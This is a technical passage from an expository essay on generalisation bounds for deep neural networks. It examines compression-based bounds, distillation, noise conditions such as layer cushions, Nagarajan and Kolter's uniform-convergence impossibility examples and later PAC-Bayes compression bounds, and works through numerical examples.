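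Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026) have since applied noise stability to transformers in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*. They define it as the average product of a function's outputs on two correlated Gaussian inputs, and use it to measure how simple the function is. Adding a term to the training objective that rewards this stability shortened training by about 35% on algorithmic tasks and 75% on next-word prediction. Their measure averages over random inputs instead of training examples, so it leaves out the alignment between data and weights that the layer cushion is meant to capture.

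## What does the argument assume, and do trained networks satisfy it?

Theorem 4.1 bounds the error of a compressed network, under noise conditions that Arora and colleagues checked on the training images. Explaining why the original network does well on new images requires further assumptions. Some are harmless, but others may be false for the networks they tested.

### A good compressed network can come from a bad original

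Theorem 2.1 compares the original and compressed networks only on the training images. Suppose a small classifier $g$ labels every image correctly, and $f$ matches $g$ on the 50,000 training images but mislabels every other image. Then $f$ compresses to $g$ without any error on the training set, and the theorem's conclusion that $g$ does well on new images is true, but $f$ gets all the new images wrong. So no proof can bound the original network's error using only its compressibility on the training set.

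Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their bound covers the compressed network rather than the original. They suggest extending it to the original by proving that a network that meets the noise conditions on the training data also meets them everywhere, but they leave this "for future work". PAC-Bayes bounds, such as those in Langford and Caruana's early paper "(Not) Bounding the True Error", usually have a similar limitation because they cover a randomised network.

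A compression bound also covers the original network if the compression works on every possible input. Truncating singular values does, so the stable-rank bound covers the original network. Randomly projecting a linear classifier also works on every input, because nearly every draw of the random vectors leaves the output almost unchanged. Grønlund and colleagues prove in general that the bound then applies to the original classifier. The same proof covers boosting, which classifies by a weighted vote among many simple rules and can be compressed to a vote among a random sample of them.

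The random compression of a deep network is accurate only on inputs where the cushions are large enough. A bound for the original network therefore needs either a different kind of condition or a proof that the cushions stay large on new images.

### A condition on the singular values

Suzuki, Abe and Nishimura (2019), in *Compression Based Bound for Non-Compressed Network*, put the condition on the weights. They split the original network's generalisation gap into two parts:

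$$\text{gap}(f)=\text{gap}(g)+\big[\text{gap}(f)-\text{gap}(g)\big].$$

The compressed network $g$ comes from a small class, so the usual argument bounds its generalisation gap. The difference between this gap and that of the original network $f$ depends only on how the two networks' losses differ from example to example. If the losses typically differ by $r$, the average difference over $m$ examples deviates from its expected value by about $r/\sqrt m$. For $r=0.1$ and $m=50{,}000$, this is about 0.0004, so coarse compression changes the gap very little.

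That estimate applies to a single pair of networks chosen in advance. The proof needs it for every $f$ that training might produce, so the size of the class containing $f$ matters again. If the class is every network of the given architecture, the bound again depends on the number of weights, and Suzuki and colleagues call this unavoidable.

The argument therefore covers only networks in which the $j$-th largest singular value of every weight matrix is at most $V_0\,j^{-\alpha}$, for some $\alpha$ above 1/2. Because $\alpha$ is above 1/2, the sum of the squared singular values stays bounded however wide the layer is. If the singular values are exactly $\sigma_1 j^{-\alpha}$, the stable rank is below 1.65 for $\alpha=1$ and below 2.62 for $\alpha=0.75$. For $\alpha=1/2$, it is about 7.5 at a width of 1,000 and keeps growing with the width.

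But a layer can have a low stable rank without this kind of decay. Each layer in the five-layer example has stable rank 10, but its 999 smaller singular values are all about 0.19. With $\alpha=1$, covering the last of them requires $V_0=190$, while a layer with the same spectral norm and true $1/j$ decay needs only $V_0=2$.

Apart from constants, logarithms and some smaller terms, the bound on the original network's gap is

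$$\sqrt{\frac{d^2h\,\big(2d\,V_0\,R^{\,d-1}B\big)^{1/\alpha}}{m}}$$

for $d$ layers of width $h$ whose spectral norms are at most $R$ and inputs of length at most $B$. With five layers of 1,000 units, $R=2$, $V_0=2$, $B=1$ and 50,000 examples, it comes to 12.6 for $\alpha=1$ and 3.0 for $\alpha=2$. The VC-dimension formula $\sqrt{d^2h^2/m}$ gives 22. So the decay helps, mainly because the width appears once under the root instead of squared, but the bound is still vacuous.

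The factor $R^{(d-1)/\alpha}$ grows exponentially with depth. As α falls towards 1/2, its exponent approaches $2(d-1)$, nearly the same as in the stable-rank bound. Suzuki and colleagues give a refined bound without this factor, but it uses measured quantities such as the interlayer cushion and smoothness, and so reintroduces the noise conditions.

They also consider decay in the activations, where the $j$-th largest eigenvalue of each layer's activation covariance matrix is at most a constant times $j^{-\beta}$, with $\beta > 1$. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=2$, the total number of units enters the leading term to the power 2/3, so 5,000 units contribute a factor of about 290. Some of the constants in this bound still grow exponentially with depth. They report experiments that support both kinds of decay. But the size of $V_0$ matters as much as the exponent, because any finite matrix satisfies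 the condition if $V_0$ is large enough.

### Checking agreement on other images

A different approach is to test directly whether the simple network imitates the original away from the training set. Hsu, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization bounds via distillation*, do this for distillation, which means training a simpler network $g$ to reproduce the outputs of $f$. Write $p_f(x)$ for the class probabilities that $f$ gives to input $x$. Their starting point is

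$$\Pr[f\text{ is wrong}]\;\le\;2\,\mathbb E\,\|p_f(x)-p_g(x)\|_1+2\,\mathbb E\big(1-p_g(x)[y]\big).$$

The last term involves only $g$, so the low complexity of $g$ controls it. The distance between $p_f$ and $p_g$ involves both networks but no labels, so one can estimate it on as many artificial images as computation allows. The complexity of $f$ still enters, but its contribution shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of generated images, so more computation can compensate for a more complex $f$.

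The argument assumes that no kind of real image is much rarer among the artificial images than in reality. Hsu and colleagues prove this for a simple recipe, assuming that the probability density of real images is smooth. With probability 1/2, the recipe draws every pixel value at random between 0 and 1. Otherwise, it adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $n^{-1/(2a+D)}$ to a training image, where $n$ is the number of training images, $D$ is the number of values per image and $a\le1$ measures how smooth the density is.

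For CIFAR-10, $D$ is 3,072, so even with $a=1$ the standard deviation is 0.996, about as large as a pixel's whole range. These images are almost pure noise, and the theorem requires $g$ to imitate $f$ on them. The guarantee that the noise covers the real images also contains an error term of order $n^{-1/3074}$, which barely shrinks as $n$ grows.

Hsu and colleagues point out that a fresh set of real images without labels would avoid this. One could count how often $f$ and $g$ disagree on 10,000 of them, add 1.5 percentage points for sampling error (Hoeffding's inequality with 99% confidence), and add the result to the bound for $g$. With labels, one could measure the test error of $f$ directly, so the purpose of using $g$ is to explain why that error is low, by showing that $f$ is close to a simple network.

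In distillation experiments, a small residual network reached test errors of 6.7% on CIFAR-10 and 0.8% on MNIST. Its observed generalisation gap was about 0.1, while a standard bound on the gap was about $10^{15}$. Distillation reduced the bound by a factor of nearly $10^{10}$ and hardly changed the training and test errors. The original network therefore inherits a bound of roughly 100,000, which is still vacuous.

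Distillation also made the bounds better reflect test error. Hsu and colleagues trained six-layer networks of widths 64, 256 and 1,024 on MNIST and divided each network's margins by its complexity bound. The distributions of these normalised margins differed greatly before distillation but nearly coincided after it, consistent with the networks' similar test errors. In another experiment, randomising even 25% of the labels shrank the normalised margins considerably.

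They also proved a bound that needs no artificial images, and it contains the stable rank. Apart from logarithms and a small factor, the complexity is

$$\frac{B\,\Pi}{m^{1/4}}\left(\sum_{i=1}^d \mathrm{sr}(A_i)^{2/5}\right)^{5/4},$$

where Π is again the product of spectral norms. The proof replaces the network with a narrower one by sampling units at random. The width no longer appears, but the sample size enters only through its fourth root, so a hundred times more data shrinks the bound 3.2-fold instead of tenfold. In the five-layer example the expression comes to about 50, against 160 for the stable-rank bound of Neyshabur and colleagues. Hsu and colleagues had hoped that this bound would capture compressibility by itself. But distilling the network still reduced it greatly, and the normalised margins still varied with width. They present it partly as a cautionary tale.

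More recent work on distillation mostly studies how well the distilled network performs. *On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation* (2026), for example, bounds the distilled network's expected generalisation gap in terms of the original network's gap and the divergence between the two training processes.

### Do the noise conditions carry over to new images?

Cushions that are large on the training images could still be small on new ones. The deep-network bound of Grønlund and colleagues depends on ruling this out. Their proof uses the following inequality for $d$ layers and $m$ examples: the share of new inputs that violate the chosen limits on the cushions and the contraction is at most twice the share of training inputs that do, plus

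$$\frac{8\ln(2m^{2d+1}/\delta)}{m}.$$

With 50,000 examples and $\delta=0.01$, the extra term is 2 percentage points for five layers and 6.8 for nineteen.

This step seems to have a gap. The inequality holds for a network chosen before seeing the data, but training chooses the network afterwards. The extra term accounts for the $m^{2d+1}$ possible limits, but not for the number of networks that training could have chosen.

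The general theorem can't be right as stated, and the classifiers $f$ and $g$ from earlier give a counterexample. The theorem allows any measured quantity that guarantees good compression wherever it is small. One such quantity equals 1 on inputs where a classifier agrees with $g$ and is enormous on all others. Wherever it equals 1, $g$ is a perfect compression of the classifier, and the complexity term is almost zero because $g$ is a single function. The quantity equals 1 for $f$ on every training image, so the theorem implies that $f$'s error on new images is close to zero, but it is 100%.

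The example doesn't involve cushions, so the bound for deep networks could still be true. Proving it would require showing that cushions on the training images are representative for all the networks that training might produce. The results of Grønlund and colleagues for support vector machines and boosting don't depend on this step, because their compression works on every input.

Nagarajan and Kolter had already addressed the problem in *Deterministic PAC-Bayesian generalization bounds for deep networks via generalizing noise-resilience* (2019), using PAC-Bayes instead of compression. They prove that if the weight matrices interact on the training data in ways that make the network resilient to noise, the same conditions hold on most new data. The resulting bound applies to the original network, without added noise or compression, and does not include the product of spectral norms.

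The argument assumes that the numbers entering the ReLU steps, called pre-activations, are not too close to zero on the training data. A tiny disturbance can switch a unit on or off if its pre-activation is almost zero. The condition is very demanding if it has to hold for every unit on every image. A network with 5,000 units has 250 million pre-activations on 50,000 images. If they followed a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the smallest in absolute value would typically be about five billionths. Nagarajan and Kolter attribute this drawback to the particular conditions they chose for ReLU networks, and think their general framework could do better.

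### Interlayer smoothness has to grow with depth

Theorem 4.1 requires the interlayer smoothness ρ to be at least $3d$, where $d$ is the number of layers, so that units switching on or off add little error. For VGG-19, which has 19 layers, $1/\rho$ can be at most $1/57$, or 0.0175. For a 50-layer network, the limit is 0.0067.

Arora and colleagues write that $1/\rho$ "is a small constant", but no single constant is small enough for networks of every depth. A value of 0.1, for example, would satisfy the theorem only for networks of up to three layers. They say they verified the conditions on VGG-19, and their appendix shows histograms of the smoothness over the training images, but they don't report a value of $\rho$ to compare with the required 57. The theorem also depends on the lower tail of these histograms, because $\rho$ has to be large enough for every training image and every pair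 of layers.

Their other numbers allow a rough check for neighbouring layers. If the switching error had the same norm as the noise and behaved like Gaussian noise, ρ would be about $\mu\sqrt h/c$, where $h$ is the number of channels. The published parameter counts imply values of about 10 for layer 12 and 0.4 for layer 6, both far below 57.

But the switching error is usually much shorter than the noise. Suppose that the pre-activations are Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and the noise has standard deviation τ. Averaging over both gives a switching error whose length is

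$$\sqrt{\frac{2\tau}{3\pi}}\approx0.46\sqrt\tau$$

times that of the noise. At 10% noise this is 0.15, which raises the estimates to about 70 for layer 12 and 2.8 for layer 6. So layer 12 may pass. Layer 6 would reach 57 only if the noise were about 0.025% of the signal. Since the number of parameters grows as one over the square of the tolerated error, going from 10% to 0.025% would multiply it by about 160,000.

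These estimates are probably optimistic because the entries of the switching error, unlike those of Gaussian noise, are never negative. A unit that switches on adds a positive output that the linear approximation leaves out, and a unit that switches off removes a negative output that the approximation would have kept. Errors of the same sign can add up in the next layer, where random errors would cancel. Noise that crosses several layers could also behave differently from noise that crosses one.

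If ρ falls short of $3d$, the induction over the layers still gives a weaker bound. Each compressed layer can multiply the accumulated error by up to $1+2/\rho$ and add its own error. Over 19 layers, these factors multiply to about 1.9 for $\rho=57$, 32 for $\rho=10$ and more than a billion for $\rho=1$. Keeping the final error the same would take about 40 times as many parameters for $\rho=10$ as for $\rho=57$, and about $10^{15}$ times as many for $\rho=1$. In a deep network with poor smoothness, the bound would again depend exponentially on depth, which the cushions were meant to prevent.

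Arora and colleagues say that ρ would not have to exceed $3d$ under a stronger assumption, that the switching error shrinks faster than the noise as the noise gets smaller. ρ would then appear in the bound instead. The estimate above satisfies this assumption because its error is proportional to $\tau^{1.5}$, and they cite an earlier result with the same power for a single layer. Whether the assumption holds across many layers of a trained network is an empirical question.

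### A few bad images

Since a single unusual image can make the cushions very small, Corollary A.1 of Arora and colleagues lets the compression fail on a fraction ζ of the training images and adds ζ to the bound. Adding ζ is enough because the compressed network can misclassify a training image only if the original network's margin on that image was at most γ or the compression failed on it. An image that meets both conditions counts twice.

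Leaving out the worst images often improves the bound. Suppose that in every layer the worst 500 of 50,000 images have a noise sensitivity of 200 and the others have at most 2, which are the two extremes for the matrix $D$. Leaving out the 500 images cuts the number of parameters a hundredfold and the square-root term tenfold. A bound of 0.5 becomes $0.05+0.01=0.06$, where 0.01 is the fraction of images left out. If the square-root term is already below 0.01, leaving them out makes the bound worse.

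The allowance also covers the smoothness condition, so the lowest part of the histograms may fall below 57. But ζ has to include every image that fails any condition in any layer. If 0.5% of the images fail in each of 19 layers, with no overlap, ζ is 9.5%.

Outliers would loosen the bound more if it applied to the original network instead of the compressed one. Unusual training images suggest that some new images will be unusual too, and we can't infer the original network's errors on those from the compressed network. In their proof, Grønlund and colleagues count the fraction of outliers three times, once for the training images and twice for the new ones.

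### Independent examples and an independent helper string

The helper string must not depend on the training data. Randomly generated signs satisfy this, and so do random initial weights. If someone trains from ten random initialisations and keeps the best, the bound has to hold for all ten at once, which adds only $\ln10\approx2.3$ to the bound's numerator, usually in the thousands. Initial weights from an earlier training run on the same data violate the assumption.

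Lemma 2 also requires that the trained weights not depend on the random signs, because otherwise the errors might not cancel. Researchers can ensure this by drawing the signs separately from everything that training uses. If they trained a network to compress well with particular signs, Lemma 2 would no longer apply. Theorem 2.1 would still apply, provided that they fixed the signs before seeing the data and checked on the training images that the compression worked.

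Hoeffding's inequality requires the training examples to be drawn independently from the same distribution as the new images. If a training set of 50,000 pictures consisted of 5,000 scenes with ten nearly identical frames each, the effective sample size would be close to 5,000, and the limit on the gap for 500 one-byte parameters would rise from 0.17 to 0.53. For the same reason, adding randomly cropped versions of the training images doesn't increase $m$, though it may help the network learn.

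These assumptions are reasonable for CIFAR-10 because the training and test images come from the same collection. They fail when a network is applied to photographs from a different source, such as another kind of camera. None of the bounds above then limits its error on those photographs, even if the network is very compressible and all the noise conditions hold.

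## Do the bounds say anything about networks of realistic size?

Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the stable-rank bound and the cushion bound both limit the generalisation gap to $\sqrt{N/m}$, where $N$ is a count of effective parameters and $m$ is the number of training images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so $N$ must be below 50,000 for the limit to be below 100%. Arora and colleagues calculated $N$ for their VGG-19 network, which has about 20 million weights.

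### The counts for VGG-19

Among the earlier bounds, the (2,1)-norm bound of Bartlett and colleagues gives the lowest count, about $10^{15}$, and the stable-rank bound of Neyshabur and colleagues gives a higher one. A count of $10^{15}$ limits the generalisation gap to about 140,000, or 14 million percent. Counting the weights gives a limit of about 20, so on this network the norm-based bounds are thousands of times looser than the method they were meant to improve on.

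The cushion bound does much better. Arora and colleagues list its effective parameters for seven of the 19 layers. The last column below shows the square root applied to each layer separately.

| Layer | Actual weights | Effective parameters | Effective / actual | $\sqrt{N/50{,}000}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,728 | 1,645 | 95% | 0.18 |
| 4 | 147,456 | 644,654 | 437% | 3.6 |
| 6 | 589,824 | 3,457,882 | 586% | 8.3 |
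| 9 | 1,179,648 | 36,921 | 3.1% | 0.86 |
| 12 | 2,359,296 | 22,735 | 0.96% | 0.67 |
| 15 | 2,359,296 | 26,584 | 1.1% | 0.73 |
| 18 | 262,144 | 5,052 | 1.9% | 0.32 |

The seven layers total about 4.2 million effective parameters, which gives a bound of about 9. The figure for the whole network must be higher, because the table leaves out twelve layers, two of which have the same shape as layer 6. Almost all of the total comes from layers 4 and 6, where the "compressed" version has several times more parameters than the original.

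Layers that compress badly can be left uncompressed. Counting the actual weights of layers 4 and 6 reduces the total parameter count to about 830,000 and the bound to about 4. Even the four best-compressed layers alone, which total 91,000 effective parameters, give 1.35. Both values exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous for VGG-19, although it is more than eight orders of magnitude better than its predecessors in terms of $N$.

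These figures also leave out several factors in the theorem. Arora and colleagues consider them probable artefacts of the proof and left similar factors out of the earlier bounds, so the comparison between the bounds is fair, though they concede that the comparison with parameter counting is a bit unfair. But whether a bound is informative depends on its full value. For fully connected networks, the parameter count also contains the constant 72, the squared depth, which is 361 for 19 layers, and a logarithm of about 24.6 for a failure probability of 0.01. If the convolutional version had the same constants, $N$ would be about 640,000 times larger and the limit would be about 7,300 instead of 9. The ratio of output length to margin and the number of bits per parameter would raise the limit further.

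In 2018 Arora suspected that compressibility was "only one part of the generalization mystery" and that some big idea was still missing. VGG-19 seemed to him to have as few as 50,000 effective parameters, but he could not see how to prove this with the paper's methods. He expected a proof to require an understanding of the structure of real images, which his analysis mostly ignores. It uses only the fact that the network is better aligned with its data than with noise.

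Norm-based bounds have not become informative since then. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, calculated a norm-based bound from 2023 for an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10. The test error was 5.84% and the bound was $3.8\times10^{21}$ percent. For a small convolutional network on MNIST with a test error of 0.5%, the bound was about 300 million percent. They attribute this to the cross-entropy loss, the usual training objective for classifiers, which favours ever larger weights. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) also describes bounds based on weight norms or spectral complexity as vacuous at practical scale.

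### What the cushion bound gets right

A vacuous bound can still change in the right direction. After 120 passes through the data, VGG-19's training error was almost zero, but its test error kept falling. The cushion bound also kept falling, though by less. Arora and colleagues conclude that the bound captures only part of the generalisation phenomenon. They rescaled it to plot it with the measured gap, so the plot is evidence of a trend within one network, not of the bound's size.

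The bound also depends on the labels. As described earlier, layer cushions were larger in the AlexNet trained on true labels than in the one trained on shuffled labels. This difference could change the bound substantially, since $N$ contains $1/\mu_i^2$ for each layer, so halving every cushion quadruples $N$ and doubles the bound.

### More training data can make the bounds larger

A bound that explains generalisation should shrink as the training set grows, because the test error does. Nagarajan and Kolter tested this on MNIST with fully connected networks of depth 5 and width 1,024. They trained with stochastic gradient descent on one image at a time and stopped when 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10, so that they could use $\gamma=10$ for every training set size.

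As the number of training examples $m$ grew, the test error fell in proportion to $m^{-0.43}$, while the bounds of Neyshabur and colleagues and of Bartlett and colleagues grew as $m^{0.68}$. With ten times more data, the test error was about 2.7 times lower and the bounds were about 4.8 times higher. Bounds based on parameter counting at least have the right trend, since they fall as $m^{-0.5}$.

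The bounds grow with the training set size $m$ because the weights grow. The product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to $m$, which more than cancels the $\sqrt m$ in the denominator. Nagarajan and Kolter used versions of the bounds that replace the Frobenius norm with the distance of the weights from their initial values, which grew at least as fast as $m^{0.4}$. The original stable-rank version would have the same problem. No stable rank can fall below 1, so if the product keeps growing in proportion to $m$, the bound must eventually grow at least as fast as $\sqrt m$.

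Choosing a better reference point than the initial weights doesn't seem to help either, because networks trained from the same initial weights on two independent samples of the data also ended up further apart as $m$ grew. The bounds still grew as $m^{0.48}$ when Nagarajan and Kolter raised $\gamma$ to the median margin, which already gives a margin loss of 50%.

The trend depends on how one trains the network, though. With batches of 32 images, the bounds fell with more data, but only as $m^{-0.23}$, while the test error fell as $m^{-0.44}$. With a single hidden layer of 50,000 units, the bounds hardly changed. At a fixed 16,384 training images, smaller batches gave a slightly lower test error but raised the bounds by about two orders of magnitude. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that small batches leave more random noise in the weights, which does little harm to the predictions but adds to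 the complexity that the bounds measure.

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, found the same dependence on training details in a much larger network, the 50-layer ResNet-50. They trained it on pictures of clothing and tracked the path norm, which combines the products of the weights along every path from input to output. With one training algorithm, the norm started at about $10^5$ and fell steadily as they added data. With another, it was about $10^{-1}$ and showed no consistent trend. When they reduced the second algorithm's learning rate (the size of each adjustment) tenfold, the norm started between $10^5$ and $10^6$ and fell by four orders of magnitude. The test error was nearly the same in all three cases.

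They also prove that, in networks with normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network, two training procedures can produce the same function at every step while the weights under one grow without limit. The margins are then identical too, so dividing by the margin does not correct for the scale of the weights, although it does in a plain ReLU network. Uniformly rescaling the weights would not change the stable rank, but it would change the product of spectral norms that multiplies the stable rank in the bound.

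### A classifier that uniform convergence cannot explain

Nagarajan and Kolter constructed an example in which no uniform convergence bound can exclude the harmless noise, even if the bound covers only the classifiers that training produces.

Each input has two parts. The first is a short vector $x_1=2yu$, where $y$ is the label, $+1$ or $-1$, and $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt m$. The second, $x_2$, consists of $D$ independent Gaussian numbers with variance $32/D$ and carries no information about the label. Training starts from zero and takes one gradient step, which gives the linear classifier $h(x)=w_1\cdot x_1+w_2\cdot x_2$ with

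$$w_1=2mu,\qquad w_2=\sum_{i=1}^m y_i\,x_2^{(i)}.$$

On a new input, the first term is $2mu\cdot 2yu=4y$, which has the right sign. The second term is random, with a standard deviation of $32\sqrt{m/D}$. If $D$ is 10,000 times $m$, the standard deviation is 0.32, so the second term practically never changes the sign of the output, and the classifier has almost no error on new data.

For each training input, $w_2$ contains that input's noise vector, which adds about $32y$ to the output, bringing it to about $36y$. Let $S'$ be the training set $S$ with the sign of every noise vector reversed and the labels unchanged. On $S'$ the output is about $4y-32y=-28y$, so the classifier gets every input wrong.

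Since Gaussian noise is symmetric, $S'$ is as likely a sample as $S$. A uniform convergence bound that holds with probability $1-\delta$ may fail on some samples, with total probability at most $\delta$, but on all the others it must hold for every classifier trained on any of them. If $\delta$ is at most 1/4, the probability that the bound fails on $S$ or $S'$ is at most 1/2, so for some $S$ it must hold on both. The classifier trained on such an $S$ has a true error of nearly zero but an error of 100% on $S'$, so the bound must be close to 1.

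The argument also applies to bounds that give a different value for each classifier, as the stable-rank bound does. In this example the weight matrix has a single row, so its stable rank is 1, the lowest possible. The weight vector $w$ has length $6\sqrt m$, the inputs have length $B \approx 5.7$ and the training margin is $\gamma = 36$. Apart from constants, the standard norm-based bound for linear classifiers, $B\|w\|/(\gamma\sqrt m)$, is about 0.94 for any number of examples $m$.

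A significant limitation of the proof is that the classifier does worse on $S'$ than on new data, whereas a generalisation bound only has to rule out the opposite. The argument might not apply to a bound that controlled only the harmful direction. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge this, but point out that existing techniques control both directions, and they show that the usual PAC-Bayes bounds also become nearly vacuous in their example. The argument also applies to counting bounds, because Hoeffding's inequality works in both directions, and covering both adds only $\ln2$ to the numerator.

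They found similar behaviour in a trained neural network. The inputs lie on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and the label says which sphere. A ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units learned the task, and its test error fell roughly as $m^{-0.5}$. They then moved every training point straight outwards or inwards to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The new dataset is again as likely a sample as the original, but the network misclassified every point in it, even after training on about 60,000 points.

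Nagarajan and Kolter say that uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), repeats this caveat, which is relevant here because Arora and colleagues trained their VGG-19 with such a penalty. The thesis also distinguishes the result from older work on learnability, which is a stricter requirement than good generalisation by one algorithm on a simple distribution.

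### Does the argument reach compressed networks?

In the linear example, setting $w_2$ to zero leaves a classifier with very few weights and almost no error. Nagarajan and Kolter note that a non-vacuous bound exists for it, and the compression theorem gives one. On the training inputs, the original classifier outputs $36y$ and the compressed one outputs $4y$. These differ by 32, less than the margin, so the original is compressible with $\gamma=33$ and almost no increase in margin loss. If $w_1$ has ten entries of one byte each, the explicit formula limits the gap to 2.5 percentage points for 50,000 examples.

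In this example, the impossibility result rules out a uniform convergence bound that also covers the original classifier. Arora and colleagues left that extension for future work, and the example shows one way it can fail. The output is nine times larger on training inputs than on new ones, although the inputs have nearly the same length. The layer cushion is therefore nine times larger on the training set, and the noise sensitivity is 81 times smaller. Noise conditions that hold on every training input can fail on practically every new one, even though the classifier labels the new ones correctly.

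Deep networks are probably less extreme. On MNIST, Nagarajan and Kolter found that the gap between the average margins on training and test images shrank as the training set grew, and that it was small compared with the margin of 10 they required. They conjecture that deep networks have a milder version of the same structure, with a simple part that decides most predictions and a noisy part specific to the training set. If so, compression would work by suppressing the noisy part.

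This would make compressed networks a sensible place to look for good bounds, but it doesn't mean any particular compression is efficient. Nagarajan and Kolter's overview of existing bounds lists Arora and colleagues' bound as "small", but it is small only compared with $10^{15}$.

### Replies to the impossibility argument

The sphere example depends on a detail of the network. Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, analysed it for infinitely wide networks, whose training they could describe exactly. Their ReLU networks have only one bias, a constant added to the output. Along any ray from the origin, the output of such a network changes linearly, starting from the same value $b$ in every direction.

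Suppose training makes the output exactly $+1$ at training points on the inner sphere, of radius 1, and $-1$ at those on the outer sphere, of radius 1.1. If $b$ is 0, the line through an inner training point rises from 0 at the origin to 1 at the inner sphere and 1.1 at the outer sphere, where it should be negative. The network then misclassifies every moved point. To classify the moved inner points correctly, $b$ has to exceed 11, and for the moved outer points it has to exceed 10. The line for a new input has no training point to pass through and typically crosses zero between the spheres, so the test error can still be low.

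Bachmann and colleagues prove that $b$ approaches 21 as the training set grows. This is the intercept of the line that passes through $+1$ at radius 1 and $-1$ at radius 1.1, so the failure disappears with enough data. A larger initial output bias can also remove it without more data, which they confirmed in a trained network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. They conclude that the failure comes from an unusual dataset, in which only the distance from the origin matters, and does not carry over directly to other data.

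This explanation of the spheres example seems convincing, and it weakens the case that ordinary networks on ordinary data behave the same way. But it doesn't affect the linear example, which has its own proof, or explain why the norm-based bounds grew with the size of the training set on MNIST.

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept that uniform convergence can fail for the trained classifier $h$, and apply it to a substitute $Q$ instead. On average over training sets, the gap splits into

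$$\text{gap}(h)=\big[\text{err}(h)-\text{err}(Q)\big]+\text{gap}(Q)+\big[\widehat{\text{err}}(Q)-\widehat{\text{err}}(h)\big],$$

where err is the error on new data and $\widehat{\text{err}}$ the error on the training set. Only the middle term needs uniform convergence. In the linear example, $Q$ can be the classifier with $w_2=0$, and all three terms are then close to zero.

Their own example uses strings of bits, where the label depends on whether more than half of the bits are 1. The learner returns the correct rule with one defect. It errs on the exact opposite of each training input (every bit flipped), unless that opposite is itself in the training set. The defect almost never matters for a new input, but it makes the learner wrong on nearly all of a flipped training set, so uniform convergence fails as before. (The published version uses an even number of bits and overlooks ties, where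 a string and its opposite have the same label. An odd number avoids them.)

To build $Q$, Negrea and colleagues replace the first $k$ bits of every training input with fresh random bits each time they make a prediction. On average this leaves the error on new data unchanged, because a training set with some bits redrawn has the same distribution as the original. But $Q$ no longer contains an exact record of which inputs to misclassify, so its error on the flipped training set falls to about $2^{-k}$. For 50,000 training inputs of 1,000 bits each, replacing 30 bits per input is enough for their theorem to limit the gap to about 0.24 percentage points.

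They also treat linear regression with more parameters than examples, where the fitted function matches the noisy labels exactly. They replace this function with the one that the same method would fit to the labels without noise. The replacement belongs to a class with a uniform bound, while the original does not.

The approach's usefulness depends on the choice of $Q$. Negrea and colleagues point out that a $Q$ that forgets the whole training set has the same error on the training data as on new data, so the formula merely restates the quantity to be explained. In the bit-string example, they knew exactly what to forget. Nobody has an equally exact description of the noise in an image classifier, and the paper does not calculate a bound for one.

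Bazinet and colleagues estimate the first term more practically, by counting disagreements on fresh unlabelled images, as Hsu and colleagues had suggested. With this method, the original network's weight norms and stable ranks don't matter. It bounds the error at 35.06% for the residual network whose norm-based bound was $3.8\times10^{21}\%$.

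## Do later compression bounds give informative numbers?

Since 2018 several groups have proved error bounds below 100% for networks with far more weights than training examples. The tightest of these bounds depend on the length, in bits, of a file that describes the network, and not on stable rank or spectral norms. Researchers keep that file short by training the network in a form that compresses well.

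### Fitting a network into a small file

By the counting formula, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 must fit into about 18 kilobytes before the limit on its generalisation gap drops below 100%. Ordinary training adjusts millions of 32-bit weights, so the recipe has to start before training. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, in their 2022 paper *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, proceed as follows:

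1. Fix random initial weights $\theta_0$ and a random matrix $P$ before seeing the data. Write the network's weights as $\theta=\theta_0+Pw$ and train only $w$, which may have a few thousand entries where $\theta$ has millions. The random numbers form a helper string, so they cost nothing.
2. Round each entry of $w$ to one of a few shared values, and keep training so that the network adapts to the rounding.
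3. Encode the rounded entries with a code that gives common values short codewords. The file must also contain the shared values and how often each occurs.
4. Put the length of the file into the weighted bound, where a file of $\ell$ bits contributes $\ell\ln2$, plus a small charge because nobody knew $\ell$ in advance.

If $w$ has 3,000 entries of 32 bits each, the file has 96,000 bits, and the limit on the gap for 50,000 images is 0.82. With seven shared values and an average of two bits per entry, the file shrinks to about 6,200 bits and the limit to 0.21. Making $w$ shorter would reduce the limit further, but eventually the network could no longer fit the training images, and the training error is part of the bound. Trying several lengths of $w$ and keeping the best adds almost nothing to the bound.

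Zhou and colleagues had earlier used pruning instead of a random subspace. They removed most of the weights, rounded the rest to shared values, and stored the values and their positions. For a small convolutional network on MNIST, this reduced the network's description from 168 KiB to 8.1 KiB, and the PAC-Bayes discount for weights that tolerate noise lowered the effective size to 6.2 KiB. Their form of the bound is suited to large complexities. When there are no training errors, it is roughly $1-e^{-K/m}$, where $K$ is the effective size in bits times $\ln2$ and $m$ is the number of training images. With $K\approx35{,}400$ and $m=60{,}000$, this gives a bound of 45%, close to the published 46%.

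One later study compressed a 5.9 MiB ImageNet network to an effective 350 KiB, or about 2.2 bits per training image. The resulting bound on the network's error is 96.5%, while random guessing among 1,000 classes gives an error of 99.9%. The bound is therefore informative only in that it is below chance level.

Lotfi and colleagues improved on both figures, as the following bounds on the error rate show:

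| Data set | Zhou and colleagues | Lotfi and colleagues, prior fixed in advance | Lotfi and colleagues, prior learned from part of the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46% | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | – | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | – | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 96.5% | 93.5% | 40.9% |

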